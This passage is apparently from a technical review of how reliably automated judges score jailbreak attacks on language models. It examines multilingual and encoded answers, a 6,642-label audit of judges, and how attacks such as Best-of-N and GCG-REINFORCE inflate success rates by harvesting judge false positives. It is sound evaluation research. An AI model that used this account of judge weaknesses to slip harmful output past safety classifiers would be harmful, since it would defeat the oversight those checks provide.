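They describe this as high agreement, with a discrepancy of 4.6%, which is the 14-answer gap between the totals. But errors in opposite directions cancel in totals. Suppose GPT-4o called x answers safe that the humans called unsafe. It must then have called x + 14 answers unsafe that the humans called safe, and the number of matching labels is

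300 − (x + x + 14) = 286 − 2x

Here x can be anything from 0 to 136, so the number of matches could be anywhere from 14 to 286, and kappa anywhere from −0.91 to 0.91. A judge that guessed at random would also produce totals of about 150 and 150, while agreeing with the humans only half the time. GPT-4o is surely much better than that, but the table provides no evidence of it.

GPT-4o's verdicts also seem to have helped determine which answers went into the sample. GPT-4o labelled exactly 150 of the 300 answers unsafe, but the three models' unsafe rates were 8%, 14% and 22%, so a random sample should contain about 44 unsafe answers. The table has no row for "invalid" answers, the category where the languages differ most. For the low-resource languages, people labelled English versions from Google Translate, which can make an answer more or less coherent than the original.

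*IndicSafeEval* (2026) compared labels answer by answer for persuasion attacks in three Indian languages. It gave annotators proficient in each language the same scoring guidelines as the judge. On whether answers were safe or unsafe, kappa was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. This is good agreement, and the shared guidelines probably helped.

*IndicSafe* (2026) had 18 bilingual annotators label 3,000 answers in South Asian languages, and GPT-4o's kappa averaged 0.63 across the languages. This figure is not comparable with IndicSafeEval's, because *IndicSafe* used four labels (safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous), and more labels give more ways to disagree. The study suggests that many disagreements are borderline cases, because kappa rises from 0.64 to 0.67 when near misses are penalised less. That rise is small, so many of the disagreements could still be real errors.

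The clearest sign of a drop between languages comes from *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), which compared two guard models with human labels on answers to 50 harmful requests per language:

| Judge | Korean | Bengali | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 100% | 86% | 86% | 70% |
| Gemma Guard | 88% | 80% | 76% | 64% |

The difference between 15 errors in Swahili and none in Korean is far larger than chance would produce, even with 50 answers in each language. But the annotators read GPT-5's Korean translations of the answers in the other three languages, so translation errors may account for some of the disagreements there. The agreement rates are also raw, so they depend on the mix of answers in each language.

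Translating an answer can change the same judge's verdict. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), GPT-4o graded the same answers in the original language and in machine translation, and its two verdicts matched on 73% to 93% of them, depending on the language and the experiment. Its verdicts on translations from two systems matched on 73% to 90%. Two translations get different verdicts about as often as an original and its translation do, so the mismatch doesn't show that GPT-4o reads the original language badly. The answers have no human labels to settle which verdict was right. The samples deliberately mixed answers that GPT-4o had called harmful and harmless, so the rates would differ on a random sample.

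Mixing languages makes answers harder for people to label too. *SpeechJBB* (2026) used spoken requests that switch between languages, and two annotators, native in English, German and Italian, labelled 180 answers as refusals, deflections or jailbreaks. The judge agreed with the annotators 85% of the time, close to the 86.7% rate at which they agreed with each other. The judge's agreement fell to 76.7% on the German–Italian mix, where the annotators also disagreed most. The judge confused a refusal with a jailbreak in only 0.6% of comparisons, but nearly all the disputes between annotators were about deflection versus jailbreak, the distinction that matters most for the attack success rate.

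### Encoded answers and answers in code

Few human-checked results cover encoded answers. SORRY-Bench decodes them before judging, but the largest other recent human-labelled set pools them with every other kind of answer. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry benchmark's judge, which looks for a refusal, decodes the answer if necessary, and then scores separately whether the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it helps someone carry it out.

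On 859 human-labelled answers from ten attacks and 12 models, this judge missed 16.4% of the harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. Maple and colleagues used the same answers to choose the judge, so its error rates on new answers of the same kind could be higher. Nine people labelled 40 of the answers, with an agreement score of 0.88 on the final verdict. One person labelled each of the rest.

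The false alarm rate can't carry over to the benchmark itself. A judge that flags 37.9% of harmless answers and 83.6% of harmful ones must report an ASR of at least 37.9%, even if no attack succeeds. Yet the benchmark reports unsafe rates of 11.1% for plain requests and 18.7% under attack. Correcting the second figure with the published error rates gives

(0.187 − 0.379) / (0.836 − 0.379) = −0.42

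or a true ASR of −42%, which is impossible. If the judge still caught most of the harmful answers, its false alarm rate in the benchmark was at most about 19%, half the rate on the labelled set. The likeliest reason is that the benchmark's answers include many more plain refusals. The labelled set can show that the judge struggles with difficult answers, but its error rates can't be used to correct the benchmark's results.

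Encoding attacks and a few other types succeeded 12% to 15% of the time in the benchmark, against 36% for role-play and templates. Maple and colleagues say that weak results under attack could mean that the target models recognised the attack or failed to understand the disguised requests, or that the judge failed to decode the answers. Their data can't separate these explanations. They also dropped one attack from the results because of a limitation in the judge.

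Decoding the answer before judging it is a common remedy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) has one model write decoding instructions based on the original prompt and another apply them, with orders not to add, remove or correct anything. The judge then reads plain text, but decoding errors can make its verdict wrong.

Judges can also give opposite verdicts on an answer that only repeats the encoded request. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, told a GPT-5 mini judge to count such echoes as refusals. It returned "refusal" for all 1,500 items that contained only encoded text. Adding encoded text to a real answer changed no more than 9% of its verdicts, so the judge could still read the answer around it. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a guard model flagged exchanges that repeated the harmful request in a code-completion task, whether or not the target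 model had added anything harmful. An attack that produces many echoes could therefore score near zero with one judge and very high with the other.

Neither study provides much human evidence. Zhang, Xu and colleagues checked their refusal judge against two "cross-family" annotators, which suggests the annotators were language models from other developers. For *Depth, Not Breadth*, one author labelled 100 answers, and GPT-5 mini's kappa with those labels was 0.68. A group of 30 among the 100 consisted mostly of answers on which two other judges had disagreed, so the kappa is probably lower than it would be on a random sample.

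Judges have a slightly better record on answers written as computer code, though the samples are small. In *Smoke and Mirrors* (2025), people sorted 91 answers to requests for malicious code by whether the code matched its harmful purpose. GPT-4 agreed on 87 of them (95.6%) and DeepSeek-V3 on 86 (94.5%). Calling every answer a match would have been right for 76 (83.5%), but GPT-4's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is still about 0.85. All 91 answers had already been labeled "bad" in an earlier step, so the result doesn't cover harmful code which that step missed. *Breaking the Code* (2025), a study of coding agents, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human labels on every sampled answer in two of its test sets. The human study was small, and even a perfect score on 30 answers, for example, would be consistent with an error rate of about 10%.

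When judges disagree about answers written in code, they often define success differently. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) had four judges grade the same stored answers to an attack that hides the request in code, and the success rates they reported differed by a factor of two to four. Some judges counted working code as a jailbreak even when it left out the harmful part. All four found that the defence under test lowered the success rate, but they disagreed on how high the rate was without it.

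## The 2026 audit of 6,642 human labels: are judges close to a coin flip?

Most of the studies above changed one thing at a time and relied on a few hundred human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, by Leo Schwinn and colleagues (ICML 2026), has 6,642 labels and varies the attack, the target model and the subject of the request together. Its headline claim is that judges do only slightly better than a coin toss on answers to jailbreaks. If that held for judges in general, most published attack success rates would mean very little. The labels show a serious but narrower problem, because people labelled only the answers that another judge had already flagged.

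### How the audit worked

Schwinn and colleagues sent 100 randomly chosen HarmBench requests to four open models: Google's Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 27B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. They excluded closed models because companies change or withdraw them without notice, and often suspend accounts that submit harmful material.

They used five attacks:

- direct prompting, which sends the plain request and samples several answers;
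- GCG, the suffix optimiser;
- GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG that uses a judge's verdicts to improve the suffix;
- PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request;
- Best-of-N (BoN), which scrambles a few characters at random, tries again up to 10,000 times, and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful.

This produced too many answers for people to read, and most were refusals. So Schwinn and colleagues scored them all with the trained StrongREJECT judge, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5. They argue that labelling the rest would have spent the budget on answers that both the judge and the annotators would have called safe.

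The annotators saw the original request, without the attack's disguise, and rated the answer from 1 to 5:

1. The model refuses and explains why.
2. It seems to engage, but changes the subject, leaves things out or avoids complying.
3. It gives some relevant information, with large caveats or gaps.
4. It mostly complies, with doubts, disclaimers or a fictional framing.
5. It complies fully.

Ratings of 3 and above count as harmful. As in HarmBench, an answer can be harmful even if its instructions would fail, because the scale measures only compliance. The cut-off is awkward because an answer with incomplete information could reasonably be rated 2 or 3. The scale also has no level for gibberish answers, which BoN's character scrambling and GCG's suffixes can both produce.

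Schwinn and colleagues labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired workers through Labelbox, a data-labelling company, for the other 4,272. The workers first had to pass a ten-example quiz. The team then reviewed 90 of the assignments and agreed with the workers on 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels. With 90 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. The paper describes no second reading of the team's own 2,370 labels.

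Label errors can't explain the low scores, though. Even if the whole 5% were harmless answers that annotators had labelled harmful, a perfect judge would still score about 88% on the balanced sample described below.

The audit compared four judges with these labels: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge, the judge from the JAILJUDGE project.

### Accuracy by attack and model

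Schwinn and colleagues removed some of the labelled answers so that every pairing of an attack with a target model had equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, which left 2,746 answers. A judge that guesses, or gives every answer the same label, would score 50% on this sample. Three of the four judges scored 51%, 54% and 59%.

The results varied with the combination of attack and model. On answers to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier scored 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B. Schwinn and colleagues conclude that how hard an attack is to judge depends on how the target model responds to it, not on the attack alone. Answers from smaller models were slightly harder to judge than those from larger ones. Accuracy also differed considerably between subjects and individual requests.

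These comparisons are noisier than the size of the dataset suggests. Each of the 20 pairings of attack and model has about 137 balanced answers, so a judge's accuracy on one pairing has a standard error of about four points. The gap between 45% and 58% is only about two standard errors of the difference, and the audit could have picked out many other gaps among its 80 results (four judges on 20 pairings). Answers to the same request from the same model also tend to resemble each other, which makes the real uncertainty larger. The evidence that accuracy is low overall is much stronger than the evidence for how it varies across judges, attacks and models.

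A judge that ranks answers well can still have low accuracy if its cut-off is badly placed. Schwinn and colleagues checked for this by calculating the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B, it ranged from 0.48 on GCG-REINFORCE answers to 0.64 on GCG answers. They describe 0.48 as worse than random guessing, but with about 137 answers the standard error is around 0.05, so 0.48 can't be told apart from chance. The 0.64 is better than chance but still poor, so moving the cut-off wouldn't make this judge reliable.

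The audit also compared the judges' scores with the full 1-to-5 human ratings and found no consistent relationship for any single judge. Averaging several judges' scores didn't produce a clear relationship either.

### What the filter does to the result

StrongREJECT wasn't one of the four judges, but it flagged every answer in the sample, so on a balanced sample it would be right exactly half the time, however good it was on the full set of answers. Any judge that usually agrees with StrongREJECT will also score close to 50%. The audit's accuracy figure therefore measures how much a judge can add to StrongREJECT's verdict, not how well the judge tells harmful answers from harmless ones in general.

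Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It occurs in studies where only patients with a positive screening test get the definitive test. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. A filter and a second judge each have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, but they tend to make the same mistakes. The second judge also flags 80% of the filter's false alarms and 95% of its true hits.

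| | Harmful answers (100) | Harmless answers (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the filter | 90 | 90 |
| … of which the second judge also flags | 85.5 | 72 |
| Passed by the filter | 10 | 810 |
| … of which the second judge flags | 4.5 | 18 |

(These are averages, so they needn't be whole numbers.)

The 180 flagged answers are already split evenly between harmful and harmless. The second judge is right about 85.5 of the harmful ones and 18 of the harmless ones, an accuracy of 57.5%. It is right about 97% of the 820 answers that the filter passed, and 90% of all 1,000 answers. An audit that labelled only the flagged answers would measure its accuracy as 57.5%.

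More generally, if the second judge flags a share h of the filter's true hits and a share r of its false alarms, then

accuracy on a balanced sample of flagged answers = (h + 1 − r) / 2

If the two judges' errors were independent, h would be 0.9 and r would be 0.1, and the second judge would score 90% on the flagged answers too. A score near 50% means that h and r are nearly equal, so the second judge labels the filter's mistakes harmful at nearly the same rate as its correct flags. The audit does show this for these four judges, but the formula leaves out the answers that the filter passed. In the example, a judge with 57.5% accuracy on the flagged answers could have an overall accuracy anywhere between 10% and 92%, depending on how it did on the other 820.

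Even with 90% overall accuracy, the second judge in the example would report an ASR of 18% when the true figure is 10%. Schwinn and colleagues are right to focus on false positives.

The audit's results suggest that the filter matters more than the attacks. Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests were among the hardest to judge, and the HarmBench classifier scored only 45% on them. A new attack can't explain that score, because plain requests involve no attack and HarmBench's validation set included them. The filter could explain it, because Llama 3.1 8B refuses most plain requests, so the few answers that StrongREJECT flagged probably included many borderline ones.

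Schwinn and colleagues found that human ratings of the answers did not rise as an attack was optimised. They attribute the fairly high ratings at the start to the filter, which had already removed most refusals. Removing refusals also affects the accuracy figures, because refusals are the easiest answers for judges to classify.

The AUROC has the same problem because it depends on which answers are in the sample, and removing the obvious refusals lowers it. The weak correlation with the human ratings has the same limitation. If a judge mainly separates refusals from everything else, its scores would correlate only weakly with the human ratings once the refusals are removed.

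The audit also has no baseline. To show that judges get worse on new attacks and models, it would need their accuracy on older answers that had passed through the same filter. Someone could run StrongREJECT on the HarmBench validation answers, keep the flagged ones, balance them, and score the four judges against the existing human labels. If the judges scored about 57% there as well, most of the near-chance result would come from the filter, whereas a score of 85% would mean that most of it came from the new attacks and models. Comparing the audit's figures directly with the HarmBench classifier's 90% in Gao's re-measurement can't separate the two causes. Gao cites the audit as evidence that accuracy drops under shifts in attack, model and data, without mentioning the filter.

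### Audits that labelled passed answers too

Two other audits from 2026 included answers that the judge had passed, and both found much higher agreement. One is the second audit in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. Annotators labelled 400 answers to two collections of jailbreak prompts, about 16 for each mix of training data used for the target models. On the 356 coherent answers, the judge's accuracy was about 80% after weighting to correct for uneven sampling. Most of its errors were false alarms, as in the paper's first audit.

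For *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, one annotator labelled 250 answers from across the whole range of judge scores. Raw agreement was 80% and kappa 0.59, even though the sample included extra borderline answers. That coverage allows the disagreements to be projected onto the full set of answers. Replacing the judge's labels with human ones would raise the ASR by 7.2 percentage points in the baseline condition and lower it by 3.4 points in another. The paper concludes that judge error doesn't interact with the experiment in a way that changes its findings. The main results do keep their order, but the two corrections differ by more than ten points, which is a sizeable interaction, and one person labelling about 60 answers per condition can't measure it precisely.

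These audits used other judges and other attacks, so they don't contradict the audit by Schwinn and colleagues. But they suggest that its result of 50% to 60% is unusual and depends heavily on which answers were chosen.

Labelling only the answers that StrongREJECT flagged also leaves out the harmful answers it missed. On SORRY-Bench, the HarmBench classifier's main fault was missing about half of the harmful answers. The audit could detect such misses only among answers that StrongREJECT had flagged. If a target model puts harmful content in stories and StrongREJECT does not flag them, the audit omits those answers and the model looks safer than it is.

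Skipping the passed answers to save labelling work is partly justified. If people read 300 randomly chosen passed answers and find no harmful ones, the true share could still be about 1%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the sample size. BoN can make 10,000 attempts at one request, and 1% of those would be 100 missed answers. Ruling out rare misses would therefore take thousands of labels. But 300 labels would rule out frequent misses, and they would have added less than 5% to the audit's labelling work. More generally, the correction for a judge's bias in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) needs such labels, because it requires estimates of both sensitivity and specificity.

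### How often StrongREJECT was right

The audit by Schwinn and colleagues measures StrongREJECT's precision directly, but the paper swaps the percentages of harmful and harmless answers. It gives the 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the 6,642 and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. It also calls the sample relatively balanced, although there are nearly four times as many harmless answers as harmful ones.

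The mistake could be in the percentages or in the labels on the counts. Depending on which is wrong, StrongREJECT's precision, the share of flagged answers that were harmful, could be a respectable 78% or only 22%, which would make nearly four in five of its positives false alarms.

Schwinn and colleagues observe elsewhere in the paper that the number of answers falls as the rating rises from 1 to 5. If so, ratings 1 and 2 together hold at least 40% of the answers, so at most 60% can be harmful, and the 78% figure is impossible.

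StrongREJECT was wrong at least about half the time in nearly every pairing of attack and model, so its low precision wasn't confined to one bad attack. Balancing the sample removes harmful answers only from pairings in which they outnumber the harmless ones, and it removed only 64 of the 1,437 harmful answers, leaving 1,373.

This is surprising because the audit defines harm more broadly than StrongREJECT does, and Souly and colleagues had found that their judges' scores were close to human scores.

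A low base rate of harmful answers may be the reason. The table shows how rare harmful answers would have to be for StrongREJECT's precision to fall to 22%, assuming it catches 90% of them.

| Specificity of the filter | Harmful answers needed for 22% precision |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 33 |
| 95% | 1 in 65 |
| 99% | 1 in 320 |

An attack that samples thousands of answers to a request the model nearly always refuses could easily produce only one harmful answer in 320, so the 22% doesn't show that StrongREJECT has lost its ability to judge. Testing that would require knowing how many answers it passed and how many of those were harmful.

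Precision still matters to researchers who report an ASR. When Schwinn and colleagues multiply each attack's ASR by it, as Gao suggests, BoN goes from the apparent best attack in their main example to the worst. The pooled 22% is specific to this mix of attacks, models and requests, so researchers shouldn't reuse it in other work.

The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. The introduction once gives the number of labels as 6,442, although 2,370 and 4,272 add up to 6,642, and one sentence mentions four attack methods where the paper lists five. The introduction describes the judges as slightly better than a coin flip, but the conclusion describes them as no better. None of these changes a result, but they are a reason to use the released data instead of the summary figures.

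### Why more judges didn't help

Researchers often respond to an unreliable judge by adding others. Schwinn and colleagues tested whether agreement among judges is a sign that they are right. If a share p of the judges calls an answer harmful, their Judge Concordance score is

S = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is the binary entropy, a measure of how evenly the votes split. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19 and an even split scores 0. The audit averaged this concordance score over the answers to each of the 100 requests and compared it with the judges' average accuracy on the same request. Concordance didn't reliably predict accuracy. For several requests, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

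The filter makes such cases more likely. Every request in the audit is harmful, and StrongREJECT flagged every answer as harmful. Suppose only 10% of the flagged answers to some request are truly harmful, and the other judges react to the same features as StrongREJECT and flag all the answers. Their concordance is then 1 and their accuracy is 10%. Llama Guard 3's verdicts on blank answers showed that it relies heavily on the request, so it may well flag a confused or evasive answer to a harmful question.

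This is where the audit has the clearest lesson for practice, because many papers confirm a judge's positives with a second judge. Take flagged answers of which 22% are harmful, and a second judge with the rates from the invented example, so that it flags 95% of the true hits and 80% of the false alarms. Among the answers that both judges flag, the harmful share is

0.22 × 0.95 / (0.22 × 0.95 + 0.78 × 0.80) = 0.25

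The second judge raised precision from 22% to 25%. A second judge with 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity and independent errors would have raised it to 72%. A panel's usefulness therefore depends on how much its judges' errors differ, and you can't tell that from the number of judges. This also applies to the rule in the red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which required four of five judges to agree.

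*ShallowDefend* (2026), which presents a defence against multi-turn attacks, also compares judges with each other using the phi coefficient. This measures the correlation between two sets of yes/no verdicts, and is 1 when they match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. All pairs of judges had positive but only moderate correlations, which the paper sensibly gives as a reason to report results under several judges.

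The defended model also records its own decision about each conversation, and this decision correlated with the outside judges about as well as the judges did with each other. *ShallowDefend* treats this as support for using the decision as a training signal. The support is weak without human labels, since the model and the judges could be making the same mistakes.

### JudgeStressTest

Schwinn and colleagues released two datasets drawn from the audit. One of them, JudgeStressTest, contains the 971 hardest answers, those on which at most one of the four judges matched the human label. They selected these from a set balanced between harmful and harmless answers.

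Schwinn and colleagues checked whether these answers would be hard for a judge that had no part in choosing them. They left out one judge at a time and selected answers using only the other three. They report that the left-out judge did much worse on the answers that the other three had all got wrong. For three of the judges, accuracy fell from 51–59% overall to 17–30% on those answers. Where exactly one of the other three had been right, accuracy ranged from 34% to 45%. They conclude that the test isolates failures common to all judges.

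Most of these numbers fit a simpler explanation, that the judges share a general leaning towards "harmful" rather than confusion over the same answers. For example, four judges could each flag 85% of the harmful answers and 70% of the harmless ones, with otherwise independent errors.

| | Imaginary judges | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy overall | 57.5% | 51% to 59% (three judges) |
| Accuracy where the other three were all wrong | 31% | 17% to 30% (three judges) |
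| Accuracy where exactly one of the other three was right | 36% | 34% to 45% |
| Size of the stress test, out of 2,746 | 911 | 971 |

The imaginary judges do badly on the selected answers because they all lean towards "harmful". When three of them are wrong, the answer is nearly always harmless, so the fourth often gets it wrong too. The real judges do somewhat worse than the imaginary ones on these answers, so they probably also share some confusion about particular cases. Averaging their scores would have helped if their errors were as independent as the imaginary judges', but the audit found that it didn't, which also suggests shared confusion. A majority vote would barely have helped even the imaginary judges, since three voting together would be right 57.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for one alone.

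If the real judges do lean this way, JudgeStressTest consists mostly of harmless answers. With the hypothetical judges, 98% of the answers would be harmless, so a judge that labelled every answer harmless would be 98% accurate. Anyone using the dataset to compare new judges should check the split first and report sensitivity and specificity separately. Accuracy on the dataset also doesn't estimate a judge's accuracy in ordinary use, because the dataset was built so that the four original judges average at most 25% on it.

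### ReliableBench

The other dataset, ReliableBench, instead keeps the 41 requests whose answers the judges labelled most accurately. Average accuracy on these was 70%, compared with a figure for all 100 requests that is 57% in the text and 53% in a figure caption. The paper introduces ReliableBench as a set of examples on which judges strongly agree with each other, but describes choosing the requests by accuracy, and the audit shows that agreement between judges is not the same as accuracy.

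Schwinn and colleagues chose the 41 requests and scored them on the same labelled answers, so some will have been selected by luck. There are about 27 answers per request (2,746 in total), so chance alone gives a request's average accuracy a standard error of about 5 points if the four judges err independently, or 9 if they always give the same verdict. The best 41 of 100 requests scored 13 points above the average, which implies that measured accuracy varied between requests with a standard deviation of about 14 points. Removing the variation due to chance leaves an expected gain of 7 to 11 points on new answers, or an accuracy of 64% to 68% instead of 70%. Starting from 53% gives a similar range. Most of the improvement is probably real, at least for the same four judges on the same attacks and models.

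Schwinn and colleagues checked the result for different attacks and target models, and found that accuracy declined in much the same way as they added harder requests. But these checks used subsets of the answers they had used to rank the requests, so they didn't test unseen attacks or models. The released labels make it possible to test unseen models, by choosing the requests with two of the target models and measuring accuracy on the other two.

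Some requests may also look "reliable" only because the target models often comply with them. The audit balanced harmful and harmless answers within each pairing of attack and model, but not within each request. If the judges flagged 90% of all answers regardless of content, they would be right 74% of the time on a request where 80% of the answers are harmful, but only 26% of the time on one where 20% are. Ranking requests by accuracy would then select those that the target models comply with, even though the judges are no better at reading the answers. On a safer target model, the same requests would produce mostly harmless answers and the apparent reliability would disappear.

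Even if the 41 requests are easier to judge, using only them changes what the benchmark measures. The audit found that accuracy differs by subject, and the paper suggests that subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to judge than explicit violence. Dropping the other 59 requests would remove more of the difficult subjects than the easy ones, so an attack or defence could look good or bad because of which subjects remain.

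## Attacks that draw many answers or train on the judge's score

Schwinn and colleagues chose the five attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* partly by how much each one uses a judge while it runs. Direct prompting and GCG use a judge only after producing their answers. Best-of-N (BoN) and GCG-REINFORCE search for answers that the judge flags, so they collect its false positives along with any real jailbreaks. The measured ASR can therefore be badly inflated even if the judge is exactly as accurate on each kind of answer as it was in validation.

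Schwinn and colleagues list PAIR among the attacks that run without judge feedback, but they also describe it, correctly, as refining its prompt with feedback from a safety judge. The feedback probably has only a small effect, because PAIR's search is short (its original paper describes jailbreaks in twenty queries).

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a target model never gives a harmful answer to some request, and the judge wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless answers. After N independent draws, the chance that the judge has flagged at least one answer is

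1 − 0.999^N

| Answers drawn | Chance of at least one false alarm | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10 |

An attack that never works would have an ASR of about 10% with 100 draws per request, and nearly 100% with 10,000.

One false alarm in 1,000 is a demanding standard. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares several judges with human labels on two sets of answers. The best judge, JADES, wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmless answers in the first set and 3.9% in the second. The second set leaves out refusals, which are easy to judge, so the rate over all of an attack's answers should be much lower. If one in 40 harmless answers were not refusals, and the judge wrongly flagged 3.9% of those and none of the refusals, it would flag about one in 1,000 harmless answers overall.

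The table assumes every request is equally likely to produce a false alarm, which is the worst case for a given average rate. Suppose instead that all false alarms come from a tenth of the requests, and that the judge flags one in 100 harmless answers to those requests. The average rate is still one in 1,000, but an attack that never works would have an ASR of 6% after 100 draws and could never exceed 10%.

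When an attack draws many answers, real successes arrive early, while false alarms keep coming. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had language models write up to 200 solutions to each task, accepted the first one that passed a benchmark's standard tests, and then checked it with a much larger set of tests. As they allowed more attempts, a larger share of the accepted solutions were wrong. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and the remaining hard tasks were more likely to yield code that passed by accident.

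The same thing should happen with jailbreaks. Suppose the target model gives a harmful answer 5% of the time to 50 requests and never to another 50. The judge catches every harmful answer but also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones, and the attack stops at the first flag.

| Answers drawn per request | Reported ASR | Requests where the flagged answer is harmful | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 20 | 96% |
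| 100 | 54% | 49 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 49 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 49 | 49% |

The judge and the target model are the same in every row. After 100 draws the attack has found nearly all the real successes, and almost all of the later rise in ASR comes from false positives. Comparing an attack that draws ten answers with one that draws 10,000 would therefore favour the second even if the two were equally good.

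### Training on the judge's score

GCG-REINFORCE can run into this problem without thousands of draws. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) introduced the attack, which tries to maximise the probability of a harmful response, using a judge's score as the measure of harm. The average score rises if the target model gives more harmful answers, but also if it gives more harmless answers that the judge mistakes for harmful ones. The objective doesn't distinguish between the two. The paper acknowledges that a judge's shortcomings affect the objective and predicts that judges will improve over time.

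How much this happens in practice is less clear. The best comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* is between GCG-REINFORCE and plain GCG. Both optimise a suffix, but only GCG-REINFORCE uses a judge to guide the search. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.16 lower for GCG-REINFORCE than for GCG, which fits the idea that judge-guided search produces answers that are harder to judge. But these were the lowest and highest AUROCs among the five attacks, and chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 0.12 between the lowest and highest.

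Schwinn and colleagues found that the judges' scores, the judges' accuracy and human-rated harm all stayed roughly flat during optimisation. They suggest that the attacks may be fitting noise in the judge rather than finding real harm. If an attack were learning to exploit a judge, though, we'd expect the harmful share of flagged answers to fall during optimisation. The flat human ratings are evidence against that, and the low precision seems to be present from the start.

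Optimisation could produce more harmful answers even if the ratings stay flat, because the ratings cover only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged. For example, an attack could go from ten flagged answers, two of them harmful, to 100 flagged answers, 20 of them harmful, without changing the average rating. Schwinn and colleagues partly accept this, since they think attacks mainly break the model's refusals and don't make the content of its answers worse.

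### Multiplying by precision

Both Gao and Schwinn and colleagues correct for false alarms with the formula

corrected ASR = reported ASR × precision

The HarmBench classifier has a precision of 0.835 on its validation set, so this correction removes about 16% of the reported figure. The same correction moved BoN from first place to last in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The paper's more detailed charts, which show corrected rates falling sharply for several attacks, are for Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the four target models.

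The formula is sound when each request contributes exactly one flagged answer and people have checked a random sample of those answers. If a request can contribute several flagged answers, the formula mixes two units, because precision is a share of answers and ASR is the share of requests with at least one flagged answer.

Suppose an attack on 20 requests gets flagged answers for ten of them, an ASR of 50%. Nine of the ten have one flagged answer each, all harmful. The tenth has 91 flagged answers, all false alarms. Precision is 9/100, so multiplying the ASR by precision gives a corrected ASR of 4.5%, although the attack succeeded on 45% of the requests. If the nine single answers were the false alarms and the 91 were harmful, the corrected ASR would be 45.5% and the true one 5%.

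This matters for the audit because the number of labelled answers varied between requests, and BoN can produce many flagged answers to a request that the model nearly always refuses. BoN's fall from first to last may therefore be partly due to the formula. Counting the requests for which each attack drew at least one answer that people called harmful would avoid the problem.

The formula also ignores harmful answers that the judge missed. It multiplies the share of answers the judge flags by the judge's precision, which gives the share that are both flagged and harmful. That share equals sensitivity × base rate, so it can never be higher than the true rate. For the HarmBench classifier on its validation set, where sensitivity is 97%, the corrected rate is 44% and the rate from human labels is 45%. On SORRY-Bench, where the same classifier misses half of the harmful answers, the corrected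 rate is 15% and the rate from human labels is 30%. Gao says the correction doesn't help the chat-model judges, whose main fault is missing harm.

Missed jailbreaks can be a bigger problem than false alarms. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared the automated judge with human labels and found 74 missed jailbreaks and ten false alarms. Reviewers relabelled all 84 answers without seeing either verdict, and confirmed 58 of the misses and eight of the false alarms. Multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision would lower a figure that was already too low.

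Misses matter less for attacks that draw many answers, because the model often gives another harmful answer that the judge can catch. Stroebl and colleagues make this point about code, where a model can write another solution if the tests reject a correct one. A judge that misses half of all harmful answers, independently, would still catch at least one of five harmful answers 97% of the time. This doesn't hold if the judge misses a whole kind of answer, as the HarmBench classifier tends to do with stories. The full correction uses both error rates because it has to account for misses as well as false alarms.

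### Waiting for several flags

Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers per request and not stopping at the first. If a share p of flagged answers is truly harmful, and the flags are independent, the chance that at least one of k flagged answers is harmful is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At the audit's overall precision of 22%, one flag has a 22% chance of being a real jailbreak, and five flags have a 71% chance (1 − 0.78⁵) of including at least one. Reaching 95% takes about 12 or 13 flags. In the audit's charts, a single flag is especially weak evidence of a real jailbreak for BoN.

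The judge's false alarms on a request are probably not independent, because the flagged answers all come from the same model and are scored by the same judge. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), who introduced this version of the attack in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found that their judge's false alarms followed a few common patterns. Some answers only restated the request, some were too short to be useful, some were in another language, and some discussed the scrambled text as a possible hidden message. A model that responds to a scrambled request in one of these ways will probably do so again, and the judge will probably flag it again.

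The table shows how much that could matter. In every column, 22% of all flagged answers are harmful. In the middle column, 60% of the flagged answers are harmful for three requests in ten, and about 6% are harmful for the rest. In the last column, the flagged answers to any one request are either all harmful or all harmless.

| Flagged answers per request | Independent flags | Precision varies by request | All harmful or all harmless |
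|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 53% | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 71% | 48% | 22% |
| 10 | 92% | 61% | 22% |

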